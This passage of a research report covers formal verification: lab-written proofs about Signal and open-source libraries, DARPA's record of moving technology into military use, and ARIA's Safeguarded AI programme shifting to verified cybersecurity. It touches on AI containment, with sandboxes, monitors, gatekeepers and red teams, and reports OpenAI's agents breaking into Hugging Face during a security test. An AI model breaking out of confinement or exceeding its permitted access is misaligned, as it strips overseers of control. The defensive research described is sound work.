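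Trying to write the proofs also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Anthropic stresses that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few phones or laptops use, and running in a simulated version of Linux, so they would need further work to cover the copies of these libraries that most people run.

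Google DeepMind chose a single, more sensitive target. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's AI agents proved that the compiled encryption code in the Signal messaging app matches its specification. The proof took about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million for the compiled program's instructions. The agents flagged about 1 percent of the code for people to review. The proof covers code for Arm processors, the kind found in nearly all smartphones.

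Both projects resemble the browser makers' cryptography more than HACMS. In each, the laboratory picked widely used software that it did not own, proved something about it, and left others to decide whether to rely on the proof. Both also advertise what the laboratory's models can do, so the selection problem that affects researchers and their funders could arise here with investors and clients. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes a growing business in this kind of verification that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and several start-ups. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is joint chief executive of one of the start-ups, &Truth.

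Anthropic has also used the technique on its own product. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked a Claude model to describe in Lean the company's software kit for building agents, and received 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but say the exercise did not show that the software is correct. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying experts are still necessary. Even so, Anthropic chose this problem because it needed the software to work, which makes this the clearest case of a frontier laboratory acting as its own customer.

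None of these proofs covers the systems that contain a frontier model during training. Those systems became a much more pressing concern after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

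Ideally these documents would be safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Dalrymple and colleagues had also asked for a safety case with quantified guarantees. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous for AI models as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

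OpenAI's guidelines create a possible use for proofs, but none of the measures listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* requires one. The measures include reviewing training data, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, monitoring runs as they happen, and repeatedly attacking the sandboxes that confine the models. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

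By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now isolates training with virtual machines and network barriers, and has its strongest models try to break out.

A laboratory that needs to contain its AI agents would be a natural customer for verified isolation. The seL4 kernel kept HACMS's attackers inside one partition even after the program gave them control of it, and OpenAI wants the same for its agents. But OpenAI has so far described only testing its barriers by attack, whereas HACMS also used formal proof. The laboratories have been quicker to supply proofs, and occasionally to use them, than to buy proofs about AI safety.

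### Software that comes with a specification

In all of these projects, it was already clear what to prove. Cryptographers had published the mathematics behind Signal, and the open-source libraries already had tests for crashes, which almost any program should avoid. The laboratories probably chose this software partly because its specifications were easy to find. The workflow could therefore succeed on all software of this kind and still fail where nobody knows what to specify.

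An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much a specification contributes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of four programs, including the database SQLite, with 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug breaks a rule that the software should follow, often an unwritten one. In one method, the model looked for bugs by trying to argue, without a machine-checked proof, that the code was correct. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it the rule, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. With ordinary code review, the number it found fell less, from 20 to 11.

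The test was small, and the result of eight may be too high. When researchers asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code, the newest models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. But an advocate could point out that models are getting better at inferring rules. In code review without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, they found zero, one and five, respectively.

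Dalrymple and colleagues expect this kind of progress to help. They suggest that AI systems could propose and criticize specifications and find cases where two candidates disagree, so that people could decide which one they meant. They note that the safety of a whole system can be easier to specify than the job of one part. An engineer can state that a car must not hit anything without defining what it means to recognize a pedestrian. Specifying the safety of the whole system may be enough for containment, although someone must still list every route out of a sandbox, including shared services such as the internet cache mentioned in OpenAI's guidelines.

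An approximate specification is much less likely to be enough for a model's own behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an approximate definition of harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system starts optimizing against it. An AI system also can't recover the missing rules the way it recovered some of SQLite's. SQLite's code contains many clues to what its programmers intended, but a trained network contains whatever its training produced, including the faults that the specification is supposed to rule out.

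## Whether programs with a committed user are adopted, and what they give up

Frontier laboratories have been more willing to produce proofs than to commit to using them. Defense research offers some evidence of how much such a commitment helps, because auditors and DARPA's own contractors have tried several times to count how many programs end in use. In the most careful of these counts, programs built around a user or a paying partner ended in use more often, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

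### Eighteen programs begun in 1991

DARPA usually presents its record as a list of successes, which can't be used to calculate a success rate. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies began its study for DARPA with a list of 124 unclassified products that had reached the armed services over forty years. To find the failures as well, its researchers took every new program they could identify from fiscal year 1991 and followed each one to its end. They identified the programs from budget records, directors' statements and calls for proposals, then interviewed the program managers. Earlier data suggested that transition takes five to twenty years, so programs from 1991 had had time to succeed, and their records were still fairly easy to find.

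Of the 18 programs, 12 (67 percent) had transitioned, compared with the roughly 25 percent the researchers had expected. A program counted as a success if its product ended up in a fielded system or in a major system still under development, so a component could count even if the services later canceled the weapon it was meant for. None of the 12 products was a complete system.

Insertion programs and consortia succeeded most often. Insertion programs were meant to get a technology quickly into equipment the services already had, and four of the five succeeded. In consortia, government, companies and universities shared ideas and costs, and three of the four succeeded. Together, 78 percent of these programs transitioned, compared with 56 percent of the other nine.

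These groups are only rough stand-ins for programs with a transition customer. An insertion program targets a particular system, but the service that owns the system may not have agreed to anything. A company in a consortium has invested its own money, but mainly because it hopes to sell the product commercially.

The gap between 78 and 56 percent is also a difference of only two programs. If the 12 successes were assigned at random among the 18 programs, the insertion and consortium programs would do at least this well about 31 percent of the time. The researchers suggested another explanation, that companies sharing the cost may prefer safer projects. If so, the partners raised the success rate partly by choosing easier problems.

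Another weakness is that the study's researchers decided both what counted as a transition and how much each one mattered. They regretted in the preface that "there was no time" to ask more people about the values they had assigned. They also found that their earlier list of successes from the 1990s had missed half of the 1991 transitions, so the high rate may simply result from how hard they looked.

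Other counts vary widely. DARPA's Technology Reinvestment Project, which shared costs with industry in the 1990s, had a projected success rate of only 33 percent, although its companies had money at stake. In 2013, GAO reported on Defense Department programs meant to help technologies reach users, most of which take on fairly mature technology. GAO separately reviewed completed projects in one of these programs, the Rapid Innovation Program.

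| Group of programs | Share that transitioned | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA insertion and consortium programs begun in fiscal 1991 | 78% (7 of 9) | Potomac Institute |
| Other DARPA programs begun in fiscal 1991 | 56% (5 of 9) | Potomac Institute |
| Technology Reinvestment Project | 33% | Potomac Institute, as a projection in 1996 |
| Rapid Innovation Program | 50% (22 of 44) | GAO |
| Defense programs dedicated to transition | Over 70% on average | The programs themselves, reporting to GAO |

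GAO listed a committed military user and mature technology at the start among the factors that can help a Rapid Innovation project succeed. Defense officials estimated that 88 of the 175 projects funded in fiscal 2011 had military users who had committed to pay for them in later years. But GAO had only 44 completed projects to assess, and thought it was too soon to judge the program. These figures don't show whether the projects with commitments were the ones that transitioned.

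### Three paths into service

The Potomac Institute distinguished three paths by who pays for a technology after DARPA stops. In the direct path, a military service's acquisition organization takes over the product and pays to put it into equipment. About 60 percent of the successful products of the 1990s took this path, as did six of the 12 from 1991.

The M-16 rifle shows that a program can transition directly to a service that did not initially want it. During the Vietnam War, DARPA became convinced that soldiers should carry a lighter rifle with a smaller, faster round. The Army rejected the idea because it thought the round lacked stopping power. DARPA bought 1,000 of the rifles, which it had not developed, for about $500,000 and had the services test them in combat. The test reports, together with pressure from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, led the Army to adopt the M-16 as its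 standard rifle.

On the industry path, a company spends substantial money of its own on a product and then sells it to the military services. About 30 percent of the products of the 1990s took this path, and they had the highest average impact. One was a Lucent module that turns light signals into electrical ones. The military needed it but could not buy enough to make it affordable. Lucent won a $6 billion contract with a Japanese telephone company, and the Army then got the module in gyroscopes for its Bradley vehicles, at a saving of about $400 each.

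The remaining 10 percent, which had the least impact on average, went to a service's research laboratory for more work before reaching a weapon or vehicle. One of these products was SPEAKeasy, a radio whose software could do the work of several separate radios. The Army and Air Force had both asked for the program, so it is a good test of whether an interested customer guarantees adoption.

The SPEAKeasy radio worked very well in an Army exercise in 1996. Six months later a new DARPA director ended the program about two and a half years early. The Army said it had no money for the radio in its long-term budget, and the Air Force wanted a finished product. They eventually agreed to continue the work with little funding. The program manager then happened to mention the radio to a Pentagon official at a retirement ceremony. The official formed a working group, which led to a joint program that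 all the services had to follow. The Navy, which had funded none of the research, was the first to use it.

The researchers rightly count SPEAKeasy as a transition, but the customers who asked for it hesitated when they had to pay, and it survived because of a conversation at a party.

### Lower impact, and where it was lost

The Potomac Institute rated each product's impact from 1 to 3, where 1 meant little more than that the product had transitioned, 2 meant widespread or important use, and 3 meant that it had dramatically changed how a service operates. The 12 products from 1991 averaged 1.33, compared with 1.52 for all products of the 1990s and 1.7 for DARPA's whole history. The researchers thought the 1991 programs might have been less risky than usual, and so less rewarding.

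The difference between 1.33 and 1.52 is small. Rating two more of the 12 products at 2 would have raised the 1991 average to 1.5. No product from the 1990s received a 3, which could reflect a shift toward short-term work. But the researchers noted that a technology may need time to prove revolutionary.

The ratings of individual products are more informative than the averages. All four successful insertion programs received a 1:

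- ceramic engine parts
- ceramic bearings
- linked computers for warships
- software for military planning

The two consortia that worked on optical networks each scored 2. One of them had helped Honeywell develop a tiny laser that became standard in fast Internet equipment. Programs aimed at equipment already in service therefore had less impact than programs whose partners had a commercial market.

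This is partly a result of the scale, since a better bearing for an existing missile can hardly change how a service operates. The scale is also crude. The planning software rated 1 includes DART, the logistics program whose use in the Gulf War was highly praised.

DARPA's largest successes include both products that the services wanted and products that they didn't at first. The researchers thought that customers' needs had driven about 74 percent of the products of the 1990s, and that new technology that did not yet have a use had driven the rest. Six products in DARPA's history received a 3. Two of them, stealth and the Internet, began as technology that the military had to be convinced to want. Another, a long-range Army missile called ATACMS, met a need that the Army had expressed.

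In 1999 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned DARPA against requiring the services' endorsement or money at the start of a program. It reasoned that high-risk programs seldom win early military support, so the requirement would exclude the work DARPA was created to do. The board also thought DARPA already had too few high-risk programs. A study of completed programs cannot measure this loss because it leaves out programs that never started.

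The opposite risk is that a program without an interested user is not adopted. In 1991, six programs had not transitioned, including one that was still under way. Three of the six lacked a clear objective and a transition plan, and the services showed little interest in them.

The one insertion program that failed set out to make diamond cheap enough to use for carrying heat away from electronics. It cut the price from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The services then found that they would have to redesign most of their existing systems to use it, and they declined because heat was not a critical problem for them. No user had agreed beforehand that cheaper diamond would be worth a redesign.

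### GAO's four factors

GAO could not calculate a success rate in 2015 because the records were inconsistent. This was partly because the Defense Department had no standard definition of transition for DARPA to follow. Nextgov describes a project on biofouling, the growth of algae and barnacles on ships, which DARPA recorded as a transition because the technology had gone on to further development, but which GAO classified as a failure to transition because the funding had ended.

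Instead of a rate, GAO looked for causes. It drew a random sample of ten programs that DARPA had completed since 2010 and analyzed their documents. It found four factors that contributed to success:

- **Demand.** The military or a commercial market wanted the planned technology.
- **Sustained interest.** The program belonged to an area of research that DARPA had supported for some time.
- **Collaboration.** The researchers worked with transition partners, such as research institutions or federal agencies that might buy the result.
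- **Technical goals.** The program set clear goals and met them.

GAO judged demand and sustained interest to be the most important of the four factors. Both were generally visible when a program began, while the other two appeared later. Ten programs are too few to estimate how much each factor adds. Demand is also hard to separate from ease, as it was with the Navy's battle management system.

HACMS had three of these factors. DARPA supported formal verification before and after the program, Boeing worked closely with the researchers, and the red team's tests set a clear technical goal. The fourth factor, demand, is doubtful because DARPA began looking for military users only in the last phase. If GAO was right about which factors matter most, the program's slow uptake is not surprising.

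### Twenty transitions and no contract language

Shull (2026) claims more than 20 transitions of formal methods to Pentagon acquisition programs by May 2026 in the presentation *Provable Security*. Shull is the official responsible for advanced computing and software in the Pentagon's research office, but the presentation neither lists the programs nor defines a transition. The biofouling project shows that the count depends heavily on the definition. Even so, 20 is a substantial number for a technology that had almost no military users when HACMS began.

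The same presentation lists reasons why formal methods have been hard to spread:

- The work needs specialists and unusual tools, and the specialists have to coordinate closely with ordinary developers.
- Government and industry both have too few people with the expertise.
- Managers believe, wrongly in Shull's view, that the cost and delay would be prohibitive.
- No clear policy recognizes or rewards adoption.

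All four concern people, money and rules. A better proof technique might help with the first two, but another successful demonstration on a helicopter would do little about the last.

The Senate Armed Services Committee, in its report on the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill, directed the Pentagon to develop a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research "into production environments" across the department. An earlier defense authorization act had called only for a study of formal methods tools. Shull's draft strategy, still "pre-decisional" in May 2026, has three parts: measuring costs and benefits, fitting the tools into the way the department already develops software, and giving contractors reasons to use them.

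The second part addresses a problem that HACMS didn't have. More than 80 defense programs now follow an acquisition policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year. A proof about last year's code may not cover this year's, so the proof tools have to run as part of routine development. In a presentation, Shull asks how to make the technology understandable to people other than "PhDs".

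One proposed answer is a ladder of five levels, on which a program could start low and climb as its needs and budget allow.

| Level | What a contractor would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's real architecture, extracted automatically |
| 2 | Automatically produced descriptions of the valid inputs at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate that each module, and the whole system, is free of memory errors |
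| 4 | Models of the system, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | A specification of correct behavior, with proofs of security against defined threats |

The ladder makes adoption easier by requiring less at its lower levels. The first two require descriptions but no proof. Memory safety, at level 3, is something almost all software should have, so engineers can state it without knowing what the system is for. The proof that the Little Bird accepts commands only from authorized ground stations would belong at level 4, where engineers need to know the mission. Boeing's knowledge mattered most for problems of that kind, so a program that stops at level 3 would get the benefits that depend least on having a partner.

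Contracts are another obstacle, because a buyer who cannot write the requirements cannot easily become a committed customer, however impressive the demonstration. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would begin to require proofs. DARPA and the research office later held round tables with chief technology officers from industry, and all participants supported stronger standards for resisting cyberattack. But Shull, in a presentation, was still asking contractors how the government should describe the requirements for such an upgrade, monitor progress and know whether the work had succeeded.

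### The Army's interest

In *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (the acronym refers to large-scale combat), an article on the Army's website, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) write that the Army and DARPA have applied formal methods together several times in the past decade, but that the successes are "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services." All three work for DARPA or advise its director, so they had an incentive to make the record look better.

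They also describe how news of the technology spread. In July 2024 Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army, rode in a Black Hawk helicopter that flew itself under a DARPA program. After landing, she asked how the Army could stop an enemy from hacking such aircraft. DARPA's director told her about HACMS, whose helicopter had made its last flight seven years earlier. The Army's aviation office took over the self-flying technology that December. A pilot or a general can easily see the appeal of an aircraft that flies itself, but protection from hacking goes unseen when it works.

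In 2024 the Army tested formal methods on a light off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, as part of Assured Micropatching, a DARPA program for repairing old software whose source code no longer exists. Mills and colleagues report that a red team that had broken into the vehicle still could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. This resembles the HACMS result, though the vehicle had a different problem, and is some evidence that the approach transfers between military vehicles.

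Mills and colleagues do not claim that it transfers to AI. They warn that large neural networks give adversaries new ways to corrupt data and exploit algorithms, and say DARPA is still exploring how to secure these networks. So far, the Army has been interested in the ordinary software around such systems.

Mills and colleagues report that the Army is also considering applying formal methods to an entire acquisition line instead of a single platform. That would be better evidence about ordinary use than another test vehicle, since the line would presumably include programs that had not volunteered.

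### The Reaper and the Accelerator

DARPA has begun to help pay for transition, which it normally leaves to others. *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects on operational equipment that DARPA funds jointly with the services. Each lasts about 24 months and measures how much security the tools add, what they cost, how long they take and how much expertise they require. DARPA plans to turn the results into a guide for other programs. It is working with the Army, the Navy and NASA on further projects.

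The Air Force was the first to choose a system, the MQ-9 Reaper drone made by General Atomics. This program comes closer than HACMS to having a transition customer, because the Air Force has committed a fielded aircraft and shares the cost. But the service has committed only to a trial, and could still decide not to use the tools on the rest of its fleet.

The Air Force's interest goes beyond security. Testing an older weapon after a software upgrade can take 12 to 18 months, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The tools can move some of that checking earlier and produce evidence that officials need to approve a system for use. Airbus similarly adopted the Astrée tool to satisfy regulators. A paying customer may therefore push the research toward cheaper certification, which is useful but a different goal from defeating an attacker.

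The team picked the Reaper because it had lower technical barriers than other weapons and its organization had lower cultural barriers. Customers, like researchers, can prefer convenient problems. Starting with one is sensible, but it makes the trial a weaker guide to programs with older code or reluctant managers.

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator*, a smaller scheme, offers seed money for 18-month projects that pair developers of formal methods tools with defense contractors. A red team attacks the contractor's system before and after the partners apply the tools. Comparing the two assessments will show how much difference the tools made, so this is a better test than a single assessment of a finished system. Tool developers must find a contractor before they receive any money, but they do not need to find a buyer.

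DARPA announced the Accelerator at a meeting of more than 300 people in June 2025. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders* (2025), Kathleen Fisher, who by then directed the agency's information office, said the technology was "tried-and-true" and ready for wide adoption. Some organizations outside the military services were already using the agency's tools, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives. Yet DARPA described the purpose of the meeting as starting a new market.

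Eight years after the Little Bird's last flight, wide adoption still depended on new money from DARPA, a request from Congress and an unfinished policy. That delay is within the Potomac Institute's range of five to twenty years for transition. It suggests that a convincing demonstration on a partner's system will not bring in buyers by itself. It is not evidence against having a committed customer, because HACMS had a partner but no committed buyer. The Capstone projects run until 2028, and stronger evidence will come from the programs that adopt the tools afterwards without DARPA covering part of the cost.

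## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme chose and changed its demonstrations

DARPA can approach the armed services when it wants users for a verified system. ARIA, the British research funder, has no comparable buyer for Safeguarded AI, its £59 million programme on provable AI safety, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. About halfway through, ARIA replaced its planned demonstrations on systems such as power grids and supply chains with demonstrations in cybersecurity. It published its reasons for both choices, so readers can see how a funder of safety research picks problems when nobody has promised to use the results.

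### The original plan

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted people to benefit from frontier AI without letting it act freely. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), describes a secure facility where a contained frontier model would help produce narrower AI applications. Each application would come with a mathematical guarantee for the setting in which people would use it.

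For a power grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. A frontier model would design a controller to decide how much each power station generates, and would produce evidence that the controller meets the specification. A separate program would check that evidence. Once the controller was running, a monitor would watch for trouble, and a simpler backup controller would take over if necessary. ARIA calls the system that does the checking and monitoring a "gatekeeper".

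The programme had three parts. Some teams would build tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. A new organization would do the machine learning needed to produce controllers and proofs. Other teams would apply the results to "cyber-physical" systems, in which software interacts with physical or operational processes.

Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that the demonstrations in Dalrymple's early 2024 thesis were meant to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. ARIA (2025) explained in an earlier call that it also hoped to prompt other researchers to repeat the results in more industries. A power company that used the controller would have been a customer, but much of the intended audience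 was the governments and AI developers who would have to agree on the rules.

### Why ARIA left out verified software

ARIA invited proposals for the applications in August 2024. In that call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency wrote that it wanted to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI adds no economic value beyond ordinary AI. It expected a good domain for an early demonstration to meet seven criteria:

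- The problem comes in simple and complex versions, so that researchers can work their way up.
- Scientists already understand it, and the difficulty lies mainly in the number of moving parts.
- Small errors about the starting conditions do not make it unpredictable.
- Operators need to trust the system, and unreliability keeps them from using AI.
- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan to deal with it.
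- Full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.
- Somebody already handles the problem in an approximate or costly way, which provides a baseline.

The call's long list of possible domains included balancing electricity supply and demand, controlling railway signals, running the bioreactors that make vaccines, and adjusting clinical trials.

The first three criteria made success more likely but limited what success would show. Andrew Dickson's strongest example against provable safety was a new virus in a human body, which fails the second and third criteria, so a guaranteed controller for a power grid would not have answered his objection. ARIA did not apply the criteria very strictly, since its list also included weather prediction, a standard example of sensitivity to starting conditions.

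The other criteria are more about need than ease. The baseline criterion comes closest to requiring a user, because it implies that an operator exists, but none of the seven criteria requires that operator to want the result.

ARIA also excluded verified software, the field in which formal verification had its best record. ARIA called verified software "highly suitable" for a simplified version of its method, but the AI community already saw such work as possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change people's perception of what is possible or valuable. ARIA asked organizations that specialize in verified software to suggest physical problems just beyond their reach, and said it planned a separate call later.

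This is written evidence that a funder's aims, not a user's request, decided which problems some provable safety researchers would work on. It does not suggest that funders favor easy problems, because a power grid is much harder to verify than a cryptographic routine. A funder that wants to change minds has a reason to avoid problems that people already believe can be solved. Avoiding them can be a good use of public money, since others may pay for that work, but it can also lead the funder away from the areas where users are most ready.

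### Nine teams and more than eighty interviews

ARIA looked for users early. The 2024 call had one track for product developers and another for "customers/end users", who would supply data, feedback and a description of their current operations. ARIA offered to fund both. A company that ARIA pays to describe its needs is a transition partner in the sense used here, but its participation is weaker evidence of demand than if the company paid ARIA.

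The developers' main task in the first phase was to find out what customers needed. They would write models and specifications by hand, gather data or simulators, and work out a credible path to deployment. ARIA started this work early so that users' needs would influence the tools, and planned to use the teams' specifications as benchmarks for the whole programme. This order was more sensible than that of DARPA's Strategic Computing, where public demonstrations came before the research they depended on.

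ARIA budgeted £5.4 million for about ten teams to work for 12 to 15 months. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams took part, two of them led from Oxford. The £59 million it mentions is the budget of the entire programme. If ARIA spent the full £5.4 million, the nine teams received about 9 percent of the programme's budget, or £600,000 each on average.

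ARIA has published the most detail about SAILS, a team led by the start-up HASH that works on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners, whom ARIA does not name, to build and test products.

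Eighty interviews can show which problems recur across an industry, which helps a team avoid building around one company's peculiarities. But interviewees risk nothing by agreeing that a tool would be useful, whereas Boeing's engineers in HACMS had to make the tools work on a helicopter. The partners who joined SAILS later are stronger evidence of interest, although ARIA does not mention any commitment to buy.

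The next stage would have tested that interest. ARIA planned to choose two to four application areas by July 2026 and wanted products or pilot deployments by the end of 2027. Its "stretch goal" was for an operator to be using one of the systems in its ordinary work by 2028.

### The £18 million award that ARIA never made

ARIA's largest planned award, £18 million for the machine learning work, was to go to a single UK nonprofit. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA doubted they would meet its standards for governance and security. Applicants also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million, but none of that money had to come from a user.

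Proposals were due on October 1, 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on November 28, Dalrymple says that around that time he told colleagues ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. He expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities soon without ARIA's help. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop immediately, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed to stop.

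Dalrymple's evidence was that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. Later events support him, at least for proofs, since within a year Claude had written millions of lines of them without any specialized training from ARIA. An £18 million laboratory would probably have spent its two years competing with much richer companies.

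ARIA could stop so quickly partly because nobody outside the programme depended on the work. Stopping hurt the applicants, including up to five teams that ARIA had paid to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

ARIA redirected the money to the toolkit, which it now wanted to use for software, hardware and other areas besides physical control systems. But the canceled organization was also supposed to maintain the toolkit's code from about September 2027. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and governance among the programme's open questions. A company that relied on the toolkit would have its own reason to maintain it.

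### The end of the cyber-physical demonstrations

ARIA then reviewed the rest of the programme and announced in 2026 that it would not open the second phase of the applications. The nine existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

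ARIA had wanted its demonstrations to show a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than offering everyone a general-purpose chatbot. It said it changed this plan because it had assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, and it now considers that assumption false. If people can already use such models directly, showing that a power company could use one more safely will do much less to reduce the danger.

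The table shows how the main awards changed, using the figures in ARIA's calls.

| Part of the programme | Planned funding | Planned recipients | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | About 10 teams | Nine teams took part |
| Applications, second phase | £8.2m or £8.4m (the call gives both) | 2–4 teams | Dropped in 2026 |
| Machine learning | £18m | One nonprofit | Canceled in 2025, with the money moved to tools |
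| Cybersecurity applications | £20m | 3–6 building teams and one red team | Eight projects funded |

ARIA has therefore not carried out the test it designed in 2024. Its first-phase teams could study what operators wanted, but the teams that would have built products with the new tools never started. It is still unknown whether mathematical guarantees would persuade a grid operator to use AI it now avoids. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and has left open the possibility of another call in 2027. The programme ends that year, so any new team would have little time to find a user.

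### Three tests and a verified firewall

The new thesis sets three tests for a demonstration: value, scope and scale. A mature deployment should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. This is not clearly a lower bar than the earlier one, because the 2024 figure of billions was for total value, which a few years at the new rate would reach. Scope means the kinds of system that researchers can model, from ordinary programs to systems that include physical processes and learned components. Scale means how close a verified result comes to real use, from toy examples to systems that survive maintenance, integration and attack.

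This definition of scale better addresses the concern about convenient problems, because even a long proof about a large but artificial program would score poorly. On scale, the 2024 criteria covered only whether a problem could be made larger.

Cybersecurity became the programme's initial focus. In the November interview, Dalrymple had already suggested starting with a formally verified firewall to protect connections across the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent much of this traffic over dedicated wires, but now send it over the internet, where attackers can reach it.

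Grid operators could therefore still be users, but ARIA would be asking much less of them. They would install a device at the edge of the network and leave everything behind it alone, whereas under the old plan they would have let an AI-designed controller run the grid. The HACMS team made the same choice when it placed a small authentication module between the Little Bird's ground station and its radio.

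ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, makes the case for urgency. One of its examples is Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. ARIA argues that defenders can still win if they prove that software behaves only as its designers intended, because attackers then have no vulnerabilities left to find.

In the call, ARIA also estimates that a robust defense against software attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. It starts from a worldwide cost of cyberattacks of several trillion pounds a year and attributes 30 to 40 percent of this to attacks on software alone, without phishing or compromised suppliers. The estimate is reasonable for the whole problem, but no single firewall or login program will capture much of that value. A figure this large makes a proposal easy to approve, but it is little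 evidence that anyone will install the product.

### What the new targets would cover

ARIA asked for software that guards an important boundary, protects many other systems, and has "a credible adoption pathway". It gave six examples, which applicants did not have to follow. The table summarizes what a proof about each would cover and some of what the proof would assume or leave out.

| Example target | What the proof would cover | What it would leave out |
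|---|---|---|
| Control software for a private network | Which devices may join and what they may reach, including after an operator withdraws access | How the network issues identities, and the encrypted tunnel itself |
| SSH server, for remote logins | Handling of incoming data, and the steps of logging in | The cryptographic routines and the operating system |
| TLS server, for secure web connections | Setting up a secure connection without letting an attacker weaken it | Hardware, the operating system and physical leaks |
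| Output checks for an AI model | Every output passes through the approved checks in order | Whether the checks give the right answers |
| Proof checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs | The AI systems that write the proofs |
| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools, files and connections it has been given | Whether the agent uses them well |

Published standards define SSH and TLS, so researchers can specify much of the behavior without a customer, as the developers of verified cryptography did. The private network's specification depends more on its users, who have to decide which devices should reach which machines. An earlier research project verified a version of TLS, and ARIA describes the remaining work as making such a system fast and complete enough to replace the ones people use, which is largely an adoption problem.

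Two of the examples, the output checks and the agent runtime, apply directly to frontier AI because they would sit around a model and limit what it can do. ARIA says the proof for the output checks would show that each output goes through them, not that the checks are any good. Both examples are closer to frontier AI than a pharmaceutical supply chain is, at least for claims about the software around a model. The change of direction made part of the programme more relevant to frontier AI, although ARIA no longer expects the programme to persuade the world to adopt gatekeepers.

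### An attack every eight weeks

ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one red team to attack it, at £2 million to £3 million. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue team then studies the red team's report and agrees on its next target with ARIA. The programme ends in November 2027, which leaves time for about seven cycles.

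The red team has to be independent of the blue teams, and ARIA pays it under a service contract instead of a research grant. It can watch the blue teams throughout and must report on the whole argument for a system's safety, including the specification, the assumptions and the code. The red team in HACMS exposed weak specifications, but it had six weeks for each assessment. ARIA's red team has one week, in which it may have to deal with several blue teams. AI tools may partly compensate for the shorter time.

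An eight-week cycle might also encourage teams to choose whatever they can finish in six weeks. Martin Marietta's engineers chose narrow solutions for the land vehicle under similar pressure. ARIA's teams face a red team, which is harder to satisfy with a rehearsed performance than a reporter or a congressional committee. But a team that changes its target every two months will find it hard to maintain what it has already built, as an operator would need it to do.

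### Routes to use

Ammann describes three ways the programme could have an impact. The direct way is to produce verified systems that real users can compare with what they have now. Another is to provide the toolkit, which researchers and companies could use after the programme ends. The third, which she calls "discursive", is to change what people in AI safety, engineering and government believe is achievable. Persuasion, the purpose of the 2024 demonstrations, thus remains one of several aims.

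The direct route is the only one ARIA can check properly before 2028. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme has closed. She may well be right, but a funder can say this about almost any research, and nobody can judge the programme by it for years. The toolkit is also the part of the programme furthest from outside users. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory grants, most of them to university researchers, on subjects such as the mathematics of string diagrams.

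For the cybersecurity projects, ARIA used several means to encourage adoption:

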